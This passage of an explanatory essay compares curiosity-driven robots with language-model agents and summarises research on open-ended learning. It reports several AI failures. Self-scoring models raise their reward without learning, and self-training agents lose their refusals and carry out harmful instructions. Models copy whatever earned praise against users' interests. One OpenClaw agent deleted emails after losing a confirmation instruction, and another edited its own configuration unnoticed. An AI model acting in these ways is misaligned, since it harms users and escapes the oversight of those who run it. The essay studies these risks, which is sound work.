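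Some of the repairs carry over better than others. Dai and colleagues also rewarded disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer was going. The disagreement shrank during training and was larger on unfamiliar questions, much as it does among a robot's dynamics models, and with 16 estimates the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. Counting works badly with camera images because almost every image is new. It also worked badly for Dai and colleagues, but for the opposite reason. When they sorted answers into groups by a numerical summary of their content, most fell into the same few groups.

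All of this relied on maths problems whose answers a program could check. A learner that chose its own questions would often have no such check, so nothing would tie the bonus to correct answers.

### Rewards for certainty

In research on language models, "intrinsic reward" often means the opposite of curiosity. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model for being sure of its output and found that this improved its reasoning without outside supervision.

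*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such gains last. In the main experiment, a small model answered each maths problem several times and earned a reward whenever an answer matched the most common one. In theory, each full round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. If 60% of the answers agree and the factor is 2, the share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. In real training the share rises more slowly, but it still rises whether or not the answer is right.

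With about 17,000 problems, the model at first did as well as one trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Four other rewards for certainty also eventually failed. One led to answers that were far too short, and two led to repetitive text. Training consistently collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 128 or fewer.

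A model that repeats itself is more like the agent that never left its corner than like a robot in front of a television, so these results are not evidence that language models are drawn to noise. The results do support the broader point that a learner that scores itself can raise its score without learning anything. Curiosity is only one way this can happen. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree, not in kind, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every term added to a reward gives the learner something else to exploit.

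### Agents that ignore what they find

If current agents were strongly drawn to the unexpected, they should at least investigate it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested this by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

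Some agents may have ignored the solutions because their training discouraged cheating, which would make the numbers a poor measure of curiosity. Still, the numbers contain no evidence that agents abandon their tasks to investigate surprises. That may change, because developers have a reason to make agents more curious. The settings that made agents most curious also gave the best results on the unmodified tasks.

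A novelty signal can also serve as a warning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error from random network distillation, which robots receive as a reward, to steer a language model away from unfamiliar outputs. The driving system described earlier also treats prediction error as a warning. Both methods are based on the assumption that a system's judgement is least reliable where it has little data, which probably holds for learners of any kind.

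### Agents that choose their own tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in systems that train themselves. One was Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks it can learn from and solving them. This closely resembles rewarding a robot for exploring what it can learn. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested responded safely to harmful requests less often after training itself. When they repeated the training and tested two of the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

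They found a similar decline in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on harder tasks that it generates based on its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

This resembles what happened to the simulated arm that stopped lifting cubes once lifting had become predictable. The training no longer rewarded a useful habit, and the habit disappeared. Neither system damaged anything while exploring, so this isn't the harmful trial and error seen in robots. The comparison was between models before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of choosing tasks from the effect of more training of any kind.

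Another of their results suggests that self-chosen goals aren't necessary for this. A coding agent worked through assigned programming tasks for three rounds and saved written strategies, with no change to the model itself. When it was given those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of the time a set of past cases, with the feedback each had received, and then a new request. More than 60% of the time, top models copied whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One agent, for example, offered refunds nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the past cases by hand, so the result shows that models can be misled by their own records, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

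### A restored agent in an unrestored world

Engineers can copy a program and the simulated computer around it before the program explores, then restore both afterwards. They cannot do this with a robot. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, mention that FunSearch, a system that searches for better programs, needed about a million attempts to discover a useful method for packing items into bins. They list this as a waste of resources, which it may be, but a robot arm could not have survived that many failed attempts.

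Resetting the environment may even discourage recklessness. Curiosity-driven agents playing games tended to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start, which they already knew well. An agent that lost its progress whenever it wrecked a simulated computer would have the same incentive, provided that it kept what it had learned. Nobody in this literature appears to have tested this.

Restoring an agent from a backup doesn't undo what it did outside the simulated computer. It can't retract a message that someone has read, and it can bring back a deleted record only if somebody backed up the record too. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent with access to a user's real inbox, running on a program called OpenClaw. The user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but when its working memory filled up, OpenClaw shortened the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent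 then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

This incident is evidence that software agents can cause harm that is hard to undo, but not that curiosity leads them to do so, because the agent was carrying out an assigned task. The theorem about learners that must try everything doesn't require the learner to have a body, so it could apply to such an agent, but only if the agent were guaranteed to eventually find the best policy everywhere.

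Methods for safe exploration may be harder to use in software than on robots. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and cite the statistical bounds that engineers use to tune robots. Those bounds assume that similar actions have similar results, which is often reasonable for a motor. The assumption fails easily for typed commands, because one misplaced character can turn a command that deletes one folder into one that deletes everything. A useful measure of similarity would have to compare the commands' effects, but estimating those effects is the problem the method was meant to solve.

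Software agents also lack some of a robot's physical limits. A robot arm can break only what it can reach, while many copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once. Engineers can correct all the copies together, but only if they notice the mistake. Sheth and colleagues report that another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

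### What needs a body

The findings about impact and wear depend on a physical machine. Software that only works with text has no moving parts to damage, and the formula that penalized hard contact by the Shadow hand has no obvious counterpart in text. These findings should still apply to any general learner that controls a robot, because broad knowledge doesn't make the hardware more durable. The leading models of 2025 also often misjudged what a particular gripper could hold.

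The lesson about penalties may depend less on having a body. The hand that lost reward for every clumsy touch learned to touch nothing. This happened because of the order in which rewards and penalties arrived, so an agent penalized for every faulty command might likewise learn to issue none. This too is an inference, and language models have an advantage here because they can often produce a reasonable first attempt.

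### The dispute over learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for learners that rely much more on their own experience, on the grounds that human data is running out and can't contain discoveries that people have not yet made. Its main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that had recently become the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by itself.

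"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that pursue measured outcomes, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, combined according to what the user wants. Curiosity is not their main reward, so the findings about surprise would apply only to whatever exploration bonus a designer added. The findings about irreversible mistakes would apply in full, because the agents would act in the real world for months or years.

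Silver and Sutton accept that this creates risks, because people would have fewer opportunities to intervene and systems that moved away from human ways of thinking might be harder to interpret. They also expect three safety benefits, and the evidence from robots is relevant to each.

Some researchers expect an agent that keeps learning to adapt when hardware fails or when people are unhappy with it. The robots that learned to work with damaged or worn parts support this. But when faulty readings caused a robot's finger to get stuck, being stuck earned a higher intrinsic reward. Depending on the reward, an agent can therefore learn either to work despite a fault or to prolong it.

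Silver and Sutton also expect that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. For instance, if an agent was making too many paperclips, people could change its goal before it used up the Earth's resources. This is a good argument when mistakes build up slowly and visibly, but it does not apply to a mistake that is permanent the first time it happens. Silver and Sutton also say that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

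Finally, they point out that physical experiments take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. This holds for drug trials and robot arms, but not for an agent that gains its experience from software, where a million attempts may be feasible.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal, raise safety problems of their own because designers influence the results only indirectly. A designer who wants a useful machine might reward only survival or novelty, and the agents that emerge may pursue something different from both. They compare this to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who can eat themselves into obesity and who use birth control. They also ask how a search could find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic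 one, such as a robot controller that damages the robot. This is the general problem of safe exploration, and they offer few confident answers.

Sheth and colleagues base their argument on a definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended if its later products become ever harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but easier to predict for one who keeps studying them. The second condition excludes static, which no amount of study makes more predictable, so the definition includes a fix for the noisy-TV problem. The first condition means the system keeps producing new things, so a safety test passed today may be a poor guide to what it produces next year.

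That conclusion is sound, but unpredictable products aren't necessarily dangerous. A system that invented increasingly strange chess puzzles would meet the definition without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximized together. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with examples and don't prove it. The incidents they describe involve agents they call precursors of open-ended systems. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for the technology but raises the same concern, and treats solving these problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

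Another reply is that a learner with broad knowledge rarely needs to try things blindly. Silver and Sutton agree that knowledge from human data has reduced the need for exploration, but they think it also limits what a system can discover. What a model starts with can hold it back. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, it became more certain of its first answer. Training with outside feedback can correct wrong answers, but the learner then has to try something it rates as unlikely.

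Some developers intend to build systems that start with no prior knowledge. Writing as investors in Silver's new company, Huang and Lin describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a system with no pre-training that discovers everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A learner with no prior knowledge would start out knowing as little about knives as the Sawyer arm did about keys. It could make its early mistakes in a simulator, but it would encounter only the dangers that somebody had thought to simulate.
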